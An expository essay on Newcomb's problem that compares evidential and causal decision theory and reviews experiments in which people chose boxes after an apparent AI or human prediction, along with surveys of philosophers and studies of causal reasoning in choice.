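# How people reason in Newcomb-like dilemmas, and how goal inference can misread them

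## Newcomb's problem and the two ways of valuing a choice

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment about how to choose when someone has already predicted the choice. The physicist William Newcomb devised it in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to other philosophers in a 1969 essay. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A person may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor with an excellent record forecast what the person would do, and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if the forecast was one-boxing. The person knows all of this except the forecast.

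Nozick (1991), in *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, restated the two arguments that divide people over the problem. One favors one-boxing because people who one-box almost always find the million, while people who two-box almost always find an empty box. The other favors two-boxing because the million is already either in the box or not, and two-boxing brings in $1,000 more either way. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, observes that fifty-seven years of debate have not produced a consensus.

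Although nobody is likely to meet such a predictor, Newcomb's problem is the clearest example of a larger family, the Newcomb-like dilemmas. In these dilemmas, an act is evidence about a fact that affects the outcome, but the act does not cause that fact. Such an act is *diagnostic* of the fact. Cooperating with a like-minded partner can have this structure, and so, arguably, can voting or keeping up a habit that healthy people tend to have. How people act in these dilemmas, and why, is a question for psychology as much as for philosophy.

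### Two expected utilities

Two theories of rational choice come apart here. Evidential decision theory is the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news to learn one had chosen. Causal decision theory is the rule of choosing the act whose effects are best in expectation. Both work by expected utility: take each possible outcome, multiply its utility (how good it is for the chooser) by a probability, and add up the products. They disagree only about which probability to use. For an act *a* and outcomes *o*:

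EEU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · u(*o*)

CEU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | do(*a*)) · u(*o*)

In the first line, the evidential one, P(*o* | *a*) is the ordinary conditional probability of the outcome given the act. The "do" in the second line comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal models. It stands for an intervention, which sets the act from outside and so cuts it off from its usual causes.

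*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) makes the difference easier to see by adding a hidden state *s*, a fact the chooser cannot observe or affect. In Newcomb's problem, *s* is the contents of the opaque box.

P(*o* | *a*) = Σ P(*o* | *s*, *a*) · P(*s* | *a*)

P(*o* | do(*a*)) = Σ P(*o* | *s*, *a*) · P(*s*)

The two valuations differ only in the last factor. An evidential reasoner who considers one-boxing revises their estimate of what is in the box, while a causal reasoner does not. The two therefore agree whenever the act carries no information about the hidden state, which is presumably the case for most everyday choices. They also agree when the act matters through its effects, as when studying raises a student's chance of passing an exam.

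Causal decision theory has other formulations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces one to a 1972 letter in which the philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed using the probability of a conditional such as "if I were to take one box, the prediction would have been one-boxing". Others average over hypotheses about what depends on the act. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is the better choice under all of them.

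Now the arithmetic. Let S be the sure prize in the transparent box and L the larger prize that the opaque box may hold.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | L | 0 |
| Two-box | L + S | S |

Suppose that utility is proportional to money, and that the predictor is right with probability *p* about one-boxers and two-boxers alike. Then

EEU(one-box) = *p*L

EEU(two-box) = (1 − *p*)(L + S) + *p*S = (1 − *p*)L + S

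and one-boxing comes out ahead when (2*p* − 1)L is greater than S, or in other words when

*p* > (L + S) / (2L).

With the standard prizes, this break-even accuracy is 0.5005, barely better than chance. At an accuracy of 0.99, one-boxing has an evidential expected value of $990,000 and two-boxing has one of $11,000. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, derived the same threshold in the form (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the ratio of the small prize to the large one. He also showed that the predictor need not be equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers, since only the average of the two accuracies matters.

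The break-even accuracy depends heavily on the ratio of the prizes, which matters to anyone running the problem with real money. If the sure prize is $1 and the contingent prize is $3, break-even rises to 0.667, so an evidential reasoner takes both boxes when the predictor is right three times in five. Nozick instead held accuracy at 0.99 and found that an evidential reasoner would leave the transparent box behind if it held up to $980,000.

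For the causal calculation, let *q* be the chooser's probability that the opaque box is full. One-boxing is worth *q*L and two-boxing is worth *q*L + S. The difference, S, doesn't depend on *q* or on the predictor's accuracy, *p*, so a causal reasoner always two-boxes.

Nozick doubted that many people hold to either calculation all the way. Lower the sure prize to $1, he suggested, and people who had two-boxed will no longer want to; raise it to $900,000 and one-boxers lose their nerve. He offered this as something his readers would recognize in themselves, without data. His proposal was that a person values an act by a weighted sum of the two quantities:

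DV(*a*) = W<sub>c</sub> · CEU(*a*) + W<sub>e</sub> · EEU(*a*)

If the weights add up to one and *w* is the evidential weight, this mixed reasoner one-boxes when *w*(2*p* − 1)L is greater than S. At the standard prizes and an accuracy of 0.99, any *w* above roughly one in a thousand is enough. This is awkward for the simplest form of the proposal, because it means that everyone who two-boxes at those prizes must give the evidential calculation almost no weight. Nozick left open whether a person's weights might vary between kinds of decision. With prizes of $1 and $3, the same reasoner needs a *w* of about a third to one-box, so small prizes in a modest ratio are much better for detecting a mixture than the standard ones.

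### The common cause behind the correlation

For the act to be evidence about the box, something must connect them, and the problem stipulates that the act cannot affect the box. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) represents the connection as a diagram with four points joined by arrows, where each arrow stands for a direct causal influence. Arrows run from the person's predisposition to one-box or two-box to both the decision and the prediction, and from each of those to the payoff. No arrow joins the prediction and the decision, so if someone tampered with the prediction, the person would still choose as before.

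The predisposition is a common cause of the decision and the prediction, so the two are correlated. Learning that someone has one-boxed gives us evidence about their predisposition, and therefore about the prediction. An evidential reasoner counts this indirect path when valuing a choice. Intervening on the decision deletes the arrow from the predisposition to the decision, which breaks the path and leaves only the direct arrow from the decision to the payoff.

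MacDermott and colleagues describe the two sets of probabilities in terms of data. You could estimate the evidential probabilities by watching many people choose freely and recording their winnings, and you would find that the one-boxers were rich. To estimate the causal probabilities, you would assign people to one-box or two-box at random, in a way the predictor could not have foreseen. The two groups would then find the box full equally often, and the two-boxers would win S more on average.

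A prisoner's dilemma against a similar player has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, two people choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Lewis rewrote the dilemma with Newcomb's prizes. Each prisoner may take $1,000 or leave it, and each receives a million if and only if the *other* leaves the thousand. The partner's choice thus replaces the prediction in Newcomb's problem. Lewis pointed out that one good way to predict what a person will do is to put a replica of that person in the same situation and watch. Another person is usually a poor replica, but a poor one is good enough with these prizes, since the average accuracy need only exceed 0.5005. He concluded that the dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side. The common cause is now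 whatever makes the two players alike, such as a shared temperament or a shared way of reasoning.

The prizes are rarely so lopsided in practice. A textbook chapter, *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, uses prison terms: five years each if both prisoners confess, one year each if both stay silent, and, if only one confesses, no time for the confessor and eight years for the partner. Suppose a prisoner is 80% confident that the partner will make the same choice. The evidential expected sentence is 0.8 × 5 = 4 years for confessing and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 years for staying silent, so an evidential reasoner stays silent. A causal reasoner confesses, because confessing saves three years if the partner confesses and one year if not. With these terms, the two theories conflict only if the prisoner is more than two-thirds confident that the partner will make the same choice.

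All this holds for a single round between people who cannot affect each other. When the same two players meet repeatedly, cooperating today can cause the partner to cooperate tomorrow. Schmidtz and Wright (2008) note in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* that this is an ordinary effect of the act, so a causal reasoner will count it too.

Voting among like-minded people involves a large group rather than a single partner. Suppose a citizen would gain B if her side won and would lose C in time and trouble by voting. If she reasons causally, she compares C with B multiplied by the chance that her ballot decides the election. That chance is tiny in a large electorate, so she stays home unless she has another reason to vote. If she reasons evidentially, she instead multiplies B by the difference between her side's chance of winning given that she votes and its chance given that she doesn't.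 This difference may be large if she thinks that people who share her outlook tend to turn out, or stay home, together. Her own vote is then a symptom of the shared outlook, which also influences whether the others vote.

Philosophers disagree about how closely these cases resemble Newcomb's problem. Neal holds that the prisoner's dilemma and voting are closer to a simpler "impersonal" variant than to the original, and that the usual analysis of voting excludes most of people's real motives. He also quotes José Luis Bermúdez, who has argued that none of the real-life cases proposed so far is a true Newcomb problem. However, the later evidence requires only a looser likeness, in which an act has some drawback and is correlated with something good that it does not cause.

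The medical cases fit the graph most clearly, because the common cause is a physical condition. Everitt and colleagues imagine a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats and also makes them ill. If someone hands you a kitten, stroking it would be pleasant and harmless, but people with the parasite are more likely to do it, so holding back is evidence that you are healthy. An evidential reasoner holds back, and a causal reasoner strokes the kitten. Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, studied this kind of case in the laboratory. They had undergraduates hold a forearm in cold water before and after exercise, to test whether people choose acts that indicate a good outcome without causing it.

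The textbook chapter discusses a medical case in which a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. A person who notices the desire already has evidence that they carry the gene, and smoking adds no further evidence. For that person P(*s* | *a*) equals P(*s*), so evidential and causal reasoners both smoke. Whether someone faces a Newcomb-like dilemma therefore depends partly on how well they know their own inclinations before they act, which an observer usually cannot see.

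### What a single choice leaves open

A person's choice in Newcomb's problem does not by itself show whether they reason evidentially or causally. To state the problem carefully, Neal has to stipulate that participants believe the account of the setup, care only about the money, and don't think about a later round or the predictor's own wealth. Someone who doesn't meet all of these conditions may have a reason to one-box that has nothing to do with evidential reasoning. Others may have misunderstood the rules. Some may treat the predictor as an opponent and one-box to prove it wrong, which earns them nothing if they succeed.

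Some people also one-box on causal grounds. Schmidtz and Wright argue that if you cannot rule out that your choice influences the contents of the opaque box, you have reason to take only that box. Let *c* be the probability that the influence is real. The causal expected gain from one-boxing is then *c*(2*p* − 1)L − S. With the standard prizes and the 90% predictor that Schmidtz and Wright assume, this is positive whenever *c* exceeds one in 800, so very little doubt is needed.

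This is the condition under which Nozick's mixed reasoner one-boxes, with *c* in place of *w*. Someone who gives evidential reasoning a weight of one third will therefore make the same choice, at every pair of prizes and every accuracy, as someone who reasons only causally but sees a one-in-three chance of real influence. An experimenter could not tell them apart by varying only those numbers. Making the opaque box transparent would not help either. Schmidtz and Wright would then take both boxes, but so would an evidential reasoner, because the choice provides no further evidence about the contents once they are visible.

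*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) presents a third theory, which MacDermott and colleagues summarize as choosing how one would like every instance of one's own decision procedure to behave. Like evidential reasoners, its followers one-box in the original problem and cooperate with an exact copy of themselves, but they still one-box when the box is transparent.

Two-boxing is no clearer a sign of how someone reasons than one-boxing. An evidential reasoner will two-box if they think the predictor's accuracy is below the break-even point, and with small prizes that may not take much distrust. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the writer Isaac Asimov favored taking both boxes to snub the predictor, a motive that neither formula includes.

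Cooperation and voting are ambiguous in the same way, and kindness and a sense of duty are also possible motives there. Goal inference means working back from observed choices to the preferences that would explain them, which requires an assumption about how the chooser reasons. An observer who wrongly assumes causal reasoning may mistake an evidential reasoner's cooperation for generosity.

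## What people choose when a predictor has already acted

Testing people on Newcomb's problem with real money requires affordable prizes and a predictor that participants will take seriously. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) used prizes of a few dollars and an AI system as the predictor. They ran four preregistered online studies with 1,305 participants. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if the AI had predicted one-boxing, and nothing if it had predicted two-boxing. Everyone first had to pass a comprehension check. Participants knew that their choice could not change what was in Box B, but Naito and Shirado deliberately did not tell them how often the AI was right.

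The AI didn't actually make any predictions. In Study 1, for example, the software put $3 in Box B for everyone who faced the AI. The choices therefore show how people respond to a supposed predictor, however much they believe in it.

For comparison, other participants played for the same prizes with a random device in place of the AI. The device's output does not depend on the person, so causal and evidential reasoners should both take the two boxes.

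| Study | What filled Box B | Share who one-boxed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI, pictured as a robot | 41.0% |
| 1 | Random wheel | 26.0% |
| 2 | AI, no conversation | 45.0% |
| 2 | AI, after a conversation | 42.0% |
| 2 | Random generator, no trial draws | 15.3% |
| 2 | Random generator, after trial draws | 15.3% |

Study 1 had 200 participants and Study 2 had 601. To try to make the AI more convincing, Study 2 used a chatbot that asked participants about an expensive purchase and their attitude to luck and risk. After eight exchanges, the chatbot described their personality and hinted that it knew what they would do next. The conversation had no detectable effect beyond that of the words "AI system" alone. Across both studies, the AI multiplied the odds of one-boxing by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70).

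With the random devices, between 15% and 26% of people gave up a sure dollar even though the contents of Box B had nothing to do with them. They may have misread the task or wanted to gamble, but they were not following either theory. If a similar share one-boxed for such reasons with the AI, then the prediction changed the choice of about 15 people in 100 in Study 1, and of 27 to 30 in 100 in Study 2. Naito and Shirado write that over 40% of participants treated the AI as an authority on their own behavior. That figure is probably too high because it counts everyone who one-boxed.

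They estimate that one-boxing lowers average earnings by between 10.7% and 42.9%, a range that comes entirely from the rule used to fill the box. About 43% of the people who faced the AI one-boxed. If the AI always predicts one-boxing, each one-boxer gets $3 instead of $4, and average earnings fall by a quarter of 43%. If it always predicts two-boxing, each one-boxer gets nothing instead of $1, and average earnings fall by the full 43%.

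Study 3 replaced the boxes with three short stories, which 303 people read. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer you a job, based on a prediction of whether you would interview elsewhere, and another company now invites you to an interview. In another, a phone provider has already chosen which customers will get a discounted plan, favoring those it expects to use little data, and you can now claim a free data coupon. In the third, a freelancing platform gives priority for a well-paid task to people it expects to apply only for that task. One-boxing corresponds to declining the interview, declining the coupon and applying only for the well-paid task.

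Each participant saw one story with an AI predictor, one with a human expert and one with no predictor. They made the one-boxing choice in 26.7% of cases with the AI, 36.6% with the human expert and 10.6% with no predictor. The human expert had a larger effect than the AI, so the effect is not specific to AI.

These stories are closer to ordinary life than the boxes, but they make a weaker test because participants' answers had no consequences for them and the stories gave them other reasons for choosing. For example, one participant would not want to work for a company that used AI to guess whether candidates were interviewing elsewhere. That is a reason to accept the other interview, but it is unrelated to causal or evidential reasoning.

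### Whether the one-boxers reasoned evidentially

Naito and Shirado conclude that an AI prediction moves people from causal toward evidential reasoning. Their measurements of participants' beliefs only partly fit that conclusion.

Break-even accuracy at these prizes is 66.7%. Before seeing what was in the box, participants in Study 2 estimated how many times out of 100 the AI would predict the choice they had just made. The average estimate was 62.1% without the conversation and 62.9% with it, compared with about 50% for the random generator. At 62% accuracy, the evidential expected value is $1.86 for one-boxing and $2.14 for two-boxing. The average participant therefore had a weak evidential reason, worth 28 cents, to take both boxes.

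At the standard prizes, even a slight suspicion that the choice influences what is in the box is enough to justify taking only one box. But with prizes of $1 and $3 and a predictor that is 62% accurate, even someone certain of that influence would do better to take both.

An average can hide people who trusted the AI much more. If those people were the evidential one-boxers, one-boxers should have given higher estimates than two-boxers. There was no clear difference (*p* = 0.080 without the conversation and 0.634 with it), though the first value is low enough to leave some doubt. Naito and Shirado respond by adding what they call internal coherence, a person's tendency to do what they expect themselves to do. Someone may believe that the AI has predicted the choice they are leaning toward and still feel free to choose differently at the last moment. Such a person will take both boxes however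 accurate they think the AI is. The idea is sensible, but Naito and Shirado did not measure internal coherence in anyone. They inferred it from the choices it is supposed to explain, by fitting a model that mixes the two kinds of reasoning.

The belief question also has a gap, which in this case favors the evidential reading. Participants estimated the AI's accuracy only for the choice they had made, but an evidential valuation needs both the chance that the AI recognizes a one-boxer and the chance that it recognizes a two-boxer. At these prizes, one-boxing has the higher evidential value if the two chances add up to more than 133%. A one-boxer who answered 62% would still have had an evidential reason for the choice if they thought the AI catches two-boxers more than 71% of the time. So I don't think the estimates refute the evidential reading, but they give it little support.

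The participants' own explanations show that people one-boxed in this task for several reasons. One participant reasoned just as an evidential theorist would. This person would normally have taken both boxes to be safe, but thought that if the AI was highly accurate, committing fully to Box B was the only way to get the most out of the game. Three of the six remarks that Naito and Shirado print from one-boxers describe trying to outguess the AI. These participants expected it to see them as cautious people who would take both boxes, so they did the opposite. If they guessed right, Box B was empty and they got no bonus. Either they had lost track of the payoffs, or they cared more about beating the AI than about earning a dollar. Another one-boxer believed that the AI would predict one-boxing, which on its own is a reason to take both boxes and collect $4. Six selected remarks cannot show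 how common each kind of reasoning was.

Beliefs about free will and determinism did not predict people's choices, and neither did demographic traits or warmth toward AI. People who knew more about AI were more likely to one-box, which counts against the idea that one-boxers were just naive about the technology. People with a greater taste for risk were also more likely to one-box. Several two-boxers said they wanted the guaranteed dollar, and none of the printed remarks gives the argument that taking both boxes pays more whatever the AI has predicted. Many participants may have seen a choice between a safe option and a gamble. But attitudes to risk cannot explain why more people one-boxed with the AI, because far fewer took the same gamble with the random devices.

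### Five rounds with feedback

The 201 people in Study 4 made the choice five times and saw the prediction and their winnings after each round. The AI always predicted one-boxing for about half of them, so their Box B was always full, and always predicted two-boxing for the rest, so theirs was always empty. Roughly half of the participants one-boxed at the start. That share held steady among people whose Box B was always full, but fell to 30.6% by the last round among those whose Box B was always empty.

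Naito and Shirado stress that 30.6% is still twice the rate for the random generator in Study 2, even after the AI had failed five times in a row. But nobody could have seen more than four failures before making the fifth choice, because a prediction of two-boxing fails only when the person one-boxes. The comparison is also loose because the people in Study 2 chose only once, so we don't know how many would have kept one-boxing after a random device had left the box empty four times.

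The changes in participants' beliefs don't fit an evidential account, which predicts more one-boxing as confidence in the AI grows. Their average estimate of the AI's accuracy was 57.6%, even further below break-even than in Study 2. The published regression implies that this estimate rose by about one point a round among people with the empty box, whose one-boxing declined, and fell by a little over one point a round among people with the full box, whose one-boxing held steady. A simpler explanation of the decline is that people learned from experience, and went back to the sure dollar after repeatedly finding nothing in Box B. As they did so, the AI's overall hit rate rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although its rule never changed.

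Repetition also gives causal reasoners a reason to one-box. Participants did not know how the AI worked, and some may have hoped that one-boxing now would lead it to predict one-boxing in later rounds.

### When people know the predictor's record

Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, attributed choices in Newcomb's problem to a failure to think through the consequences of each possibility. Their evidence came from one question at the end of a session about prisoner's dilemmas, and Neal reproduces its wording. Forty participants read about a fictitious program, described as recently developed at MIT, that had analyzed their earlier answers and predicted their final choice. Box A held 20 points, and Box B held either 250 points or none. Participants also read that 92% of people who had taken only Box B so far had found the points there, compared with 17% of people who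 had taken both boxes.

In this version the evidential calculation strongly favors one-boxing, which is worth 0.92 × 250 = 230 points, while two-boxing is worth 20 + 0.17 × 250 = 62.5. Of the 40 participants, 26 (65%) one-boxed. This rate is higher than Naito and Shirado found, as one would expect if evidence about the box matters to people. But the two experiments differ in many other ways, and a sample of 40 is compatible with a true rate from about 50% to 78%. Shafir and Tversky's question also had no random-device version, so we can't tell how many of the 26 would have one-boxed anyway.

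Older results favor one-boxing more strongly. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, an undated manuscript, reports that 483 of the 652 readers (74%) who wrote to *Scientific American* after a 1974 article on the problem favored one-boxing. In a small 1979 experiment by MacCrimmon and Larsson, 17 of 19 participants chose one box. Both results are weak evidence. The magazine's readers had chosen to write in, and had just read an argument for each side. The participants in 1979 may have thought their choice could affect the earlier prediction.

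The manuscript also reports two new experiments in which the majority made opposite choices. Participants imagined a game show whose host offers them $1,000. A machine has already predicted whether they will accept, and if it predicted a refusal, $1 million is in their bank account. The machine has made two million predictions without an error. Refusing the $1,000 is therefore one-boxing. In the first experiment, 84 of 99 people refused (85%), compared with 31 of 92 (34%) in the second.

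The researchers had changed three things. The second version added a sentence explaining that the machine collects information about contestants before they arrive, asked four comprehension questions instead of two, and recruited participants from a different website. The researchers thought the comprehension questions mattered most. The original two covered only cases in which the machine is right, which may have led people to consider only those cases. The longer set also made people work out what they would receive if the machine were wrong, which draws attention to the fact that their choice doesn't affect whether the money is there.

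This explanation is plausible, but the experiments cannot isolate it because the researchers made all three changes at once. They also excluded about 71% of recruits in each experiment, mostly for failing instructions, attention checks or comprehension questions. Those who passed the longer set of questions could keep all four outcomes in mind, and may have been more likely to two-box from the start. A machine with so good a record would raise another difficulty, because Neal argues that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts. A participant who might be the simulation would then have a *causal* reason to one-box, since the simulated choice determines what goes into the box.

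In the manuscript's most useful question, asked after the choice, participants imagined waking up the next morning unable to remember what they had done, and said which choice they would prefer to learn they had made. A causal decision theorist would take the $1,000 but prefer to learn they had refused it, because refusing would be a sign that they had received the million. But most participants who took the $1,000 preferred to learn that they had taken it (9 of 15 in the first experiment and 56 of 61 in the second).

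This makes it doubtful that most ordinary two-boxers are causal decision theorists in the full sense, who recognize that an act would be good news but don't count that as a reason to do it. Some may have doubted the machine, in which case taking the money is better both as an act and as news. Others may just have repeated the answer they had given a moment earlier. One-boxers were even more consistent. Across both experiments, 106 of 115 preferred to learn that they had refused the money.

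The researchers also tested whether two-boxers care less about the past in general. They asked participants whether they would rather learn that a painful or pleasant episode was in their past or their future. Two-boxers and one-boxers gave similar answers in both experiments.

### What polls add

PhilPeople's *Survey Results* show that more professional philosophers favored two boxes than one in 2020: 39% accepted or leaned toward two boxes, 31% toward one box, and 31% gave some other answer. These percentages cover 1,071 people and exclude another 714 who skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer, more than for any other main question in the survey. Among the 48 respondents who specialized in decision theory, 73% favored two boxes and 21% favored one.

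In the 2009 round of the same survey, undergraduates who took a side favored one box 40 to 35, while faculty favored two boxes 292 to 198. This offers some support for the idea that training turns people into two-boxers, but the survey did not follow the same people through their degrees. Students who find the causal argument convincing may be more likely to stay in philosophy or take up decision theory. Also, a philosopher who reports a view about the rational choice is answering a different question from a participant who has to pick a box.

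Self-selection biases other polls in the opposite direction. *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem* summarizes polls collected by the decision theory researchers Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein. Most polls outside philosophy leaned toward one-boxing, and the largest samples came closest to an even split. The most one-sided results came from readers of LessWrong, an online forum where one-boxing has long had prominent defenders. Such polls reflect the arguments circulating in a community as much as how its members would reason on their own.

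People who choose one box may not be using evidential reasoning. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes teaching the problem to undergraduates and finding that few of the one-boxers reasoned evidentially. After some discussion, many agreed that their argument would also favor one-boxing if both boxes were transparent, a case in which an evidential reasoner takes both. They thought that *committing* to one box makes it likely that the million will be there. This is a good argument for someone who can still influence the prediction, but the students applied it to a choice made after the prediction.

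### Whether anyone has faced a genuine Newcomb problem

Neal lists thirteen conditions that a genuine Newcomb problem must meet. For example, the predictor must be part of the physical world and equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. Participants must have strong evidence of the predictor's accuracy, care only about the money, and have ample time to think after someone has filled the boxes.

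The most demanding condition is that nothing participants know about themselves should change their estimate of the predictor's accuracy in their own case. Neal illustrates it with a story by other philosophers about an oracle who asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is one, and she knows that such students nearly always take both boxes. She can therefore infer before deciding that the opaque box is empty. Her choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the box, so even an evidential reasoner would take both.

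Neal argues that the 1992 question was not a genuine Newcomb problem by these standards. He regards its stated accuracy, 92% for one-boxers and 83% for two-boxers, as a minor fault. More seriously, the stakes were about a dollar, so people may have cared about something other than the money, or may not have bothered to question the program's supposed record. They had little time to deliberate, since the session included several dozen questions and lasted about 40 minutes. It is also unclear whether they thought the program's record applied to them in particular.

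Some of this is stricter than psychology requires. Neal wants a case that can settle which choice is rational, so he needs participants' beliefs to be well founded. To study how people reason, researchers only need participants to hold those beliefs, and Neal thinks Shafir and Tversky's participants probably did. The doubts about motives and self-knowledge remain, because either could change what a choice reveals.

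Naito and Shirado's first two studies meet some of the conditions well. They used real money, each person chose once, and participants had shown they understood the rules. But the stakes were again about a dollar, and some people's remarks about outwitting the AI show that they had other aims. Participants also had no evidence of the AI's accuracy. Nozick once presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time, while Neal thought many people would not. With believed accuracy at about 62% and a prize far less tempting than Nozick's million, over 40% took one box, so Neal seems to have been right, at least about people's behavior.

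The conversation with the chatbot creates the same problem as the oracle's question. The chatbot described participants' personalities to them just before they chose, and some used the description to work out what the AI must have predicted, so their choice was no longer much evidence about Box B. Study 4 violates a different condition, because its participants could hope to influence later rounds. The stories in Study 3 involve jobs and phone plans, which people care about for many reasons.

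Neal says a better experiment is possible without exotic technology. The predictor could sort people into categories and learn how often each category one-boxes. Suppose that 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% one-box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. If the predictor predicted one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 14% of the larger one, it would be right about 77% of the time for both one-boxers and two-boxers. With prizes of $1 and $3, one-boxers earn more on average than two-boxers when that accuracy is above 66.7%.

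Collecting the data is awkward because people behave differently in hypothetical cases. The experimenter would have to convince an initial group that the predictor already had a good record, then adjust the advertised accuracy until it matched what the predictor could achieve. Although Shafir and Tversky's program was fictional, they later found a simple rule, based on their 40 participants' earlier answers, that would have correctly identified 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. But they chose the rule to fit those same 40 people, so it would probably do worse with new ones.

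## Whether people treat their own choice as a cause or as a symptom

Naito and Shirado compared an AI predictor with a random device to vary whether a choice was correlated with the prize. Psychologists who study causal reasoning have more often kept the correlation fixed and varied the explanation for it. In one story the act causes the good outcome, and in another something else causes both the act and the outcome.

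Suppose 80% of people who take a daily vitamin pill are in good health, compared with 40% of those who don't, and half of all people take it. If the pill causes the whole difference, starting to take it raises a person's chance of good health from 40% to 80%. If instead the pill does nothing and health-conscious people tend both to take vitamins and to exercise, the chance is 60%, the average for everyone, whether or not a person decides to take the pill. A causal reasoner will pay for the pill only if it works. An evidential reasoner who knows nothing else about themselves will see taking it as equally good news under either explanation.

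Sloman and Hagmayer (2006), in *The causal psycho-logic of choice*, proposed that people who deliberate do what the causal reasoner does. Their "causal framework for decision making" later became known as the causal model theory of choice. *Causal beliefs about depression in different cultural groups* describes the steps. A person recalls a causal model of the kind of problem they face and adapts it to the current case. They then imagine each possible act, work out what would follow from it, and choose the one most likely to bring about what they want. For example, someone deciding how to help a depressed person may think that stress caused the symptoms, and so expect social support to be enough.

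Imagining the act is the step that matters for Newcomb-like dilemmas. According to Sloman and Hagmayer's theory, people imagine it as an intervention, so they ignore whatever usually leads people to act that way. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) gives the American draft lottery as a real-life intervention, because it cut military service off from its usual causes, such as social background. On the theory, someone who believes that health-consciousness explains the vitamin correlation ignores that usual cause when they consider taking the pill, so the correlation no longer gives them a reason to take it.

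Unlike a lottery, a deliberate choice has causes of its own, but *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality* (2014) offers a reason to treat it as an intervention anyway. A player picks one of two urns without knowing whether someone has swapped them beforehand. Picking the left urn gives her no evidence about the swap, because her choice follows entirely from what she already knew. She can learn something new only from what she observes after choosing.

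This argument works as long as people know what causes their choices. If a choice also depends on something about them that they can't observe, such as a predisposition or the state of their heart, they can learn about it from the choice. Much of the evidence against the causal model theory comes from such cases.

### Choices that follow the causal story

Hagmayer and Sloman (2009), in *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions*, tested the theory in four experiments. In the first two, participants based their choices on the causal structure behind a scenario rather than on the statistical relation between acts and outcomes. In the other two, participants treated choices and interventions similarly. So people didn't treat a deliberate choice as evidence of its usual causes, the way they would treat an act they had merely observed.

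An earlier study by the same pair illustrates the comparison. Participants learned that a factor A was correlated with a desirable outcome. They wanted to bring A about when told that it caused the outcome, but were comparatively indifferent when told that an unobserved third factor caused both (described in Nichols and Danks, 2007, *Decision Making Using Learned Causal Structures*).

A causal reasoner should be indifferent to bringing A about if doing so requires no sacrifice. A stricter test would require people to give something up to bring A about, as Newcomb's problem does, and see whether they refuse. Using common-cause stories to rule out evidential reasoning is also a problem because most people, like the smoker who has already noticed the desire to smoke, have a fair idea of how health-conscious they are before they decide about the pill. Even an evidential reasoner would then see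 hardly any reason to take it. A preference for acting on real causes is therefore good evidence that people think about causal structure, but weaker evidence that they would two-box.

Saito and Shimazaki (2010) tested the theory independently in *Causal reasoning in decision making*. Participants considered a common cause with two effects and estimated how likely one effect was after someone had deliberately chosen the other, after an intervention had produced it, or after they had simply observed it. The estimates for choices resembled those for interventions, as the theory predicts.

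However, the estimates for choices did not reflect how common the cause was, though they should have. Suppose the cause always produces the second effect and nothing else does. If the cause is present in 80% of cases, the second effect has an 80% chance of occurring whatever anyone does about the first. Participants again neglected the common cause in a further experiment that varied the strength of the causal links. They seem to have ignored the cause altogether, rather than only cutting its link to the chosen act.

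Saito and Shimazaki take this as support for the theory, which they interpret as the claim that people use the structure of a causal model and ignore its numbers. Ignoring the numbers is a mistake by the standards of causal decision theory, but often a harmless one. In Newcomb's problem, for example, a causal reasoner takes both boxes whatever the chance that the opaque box is full. The mistake would matter more to someone deciding how much to pay to play.

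Nichols and Danks asked whether people can also use causal knowledge they have to work out for themselves. In their experiment, 48 students at Carnegie Mellon University played plant biologists trying to make flowers bloom. The students saw several dozen cases, one at a time, each showing which of two fertilizers someone had applied and whether the plant had bloomed. Then they chose a fertilizer to apply themselves and won $1 if the flower bloomed.

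In one condition, plants bloomed 75% of the time with Fertilizer 1 and never without it, while Fertilizer 2 had no effect. Of the 48 participants, 45 (94%) chose Fertilizer 1. In the other condition both fertilizers worked, but Fertilizer 1 was much stronger, and 39 participants (81%) chose it.

People were worse at rating the strengths numerically. On a scale from −100 (always prevents blooming) to +100 (always produces it), they gave the useless fertilizer an average of −23, as if it harmed the plants. Yet nearly everyone chose the fertilizer they had rated as stronger. People can evidently choose well using causal beliefs that they describe inaccurately, so verbal reports in this area should be treated with caution.

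A second experiment used a causal chain in which fertilizer adds nitrogen to the soil and nitrogen makes roses bloom. Participants earned $1 if they applied nitrogen and the rose bloomed, and $3 if they applied fertilizer and it bloomed. Nitrogen worked more often, but fertilizer had the higher expected payoff. Sixteen participants read the probabilities in a short story. The rose would bloom 80% of the time with nitrogen and 60% with fertilizer, so the expected payoffs were $0.80 and $1.80. Eleven of the 16 chose fertilizer, as people would if they weighed payoffs as well as probabilities, but 11 out of 16 is too few to rule out guessing.

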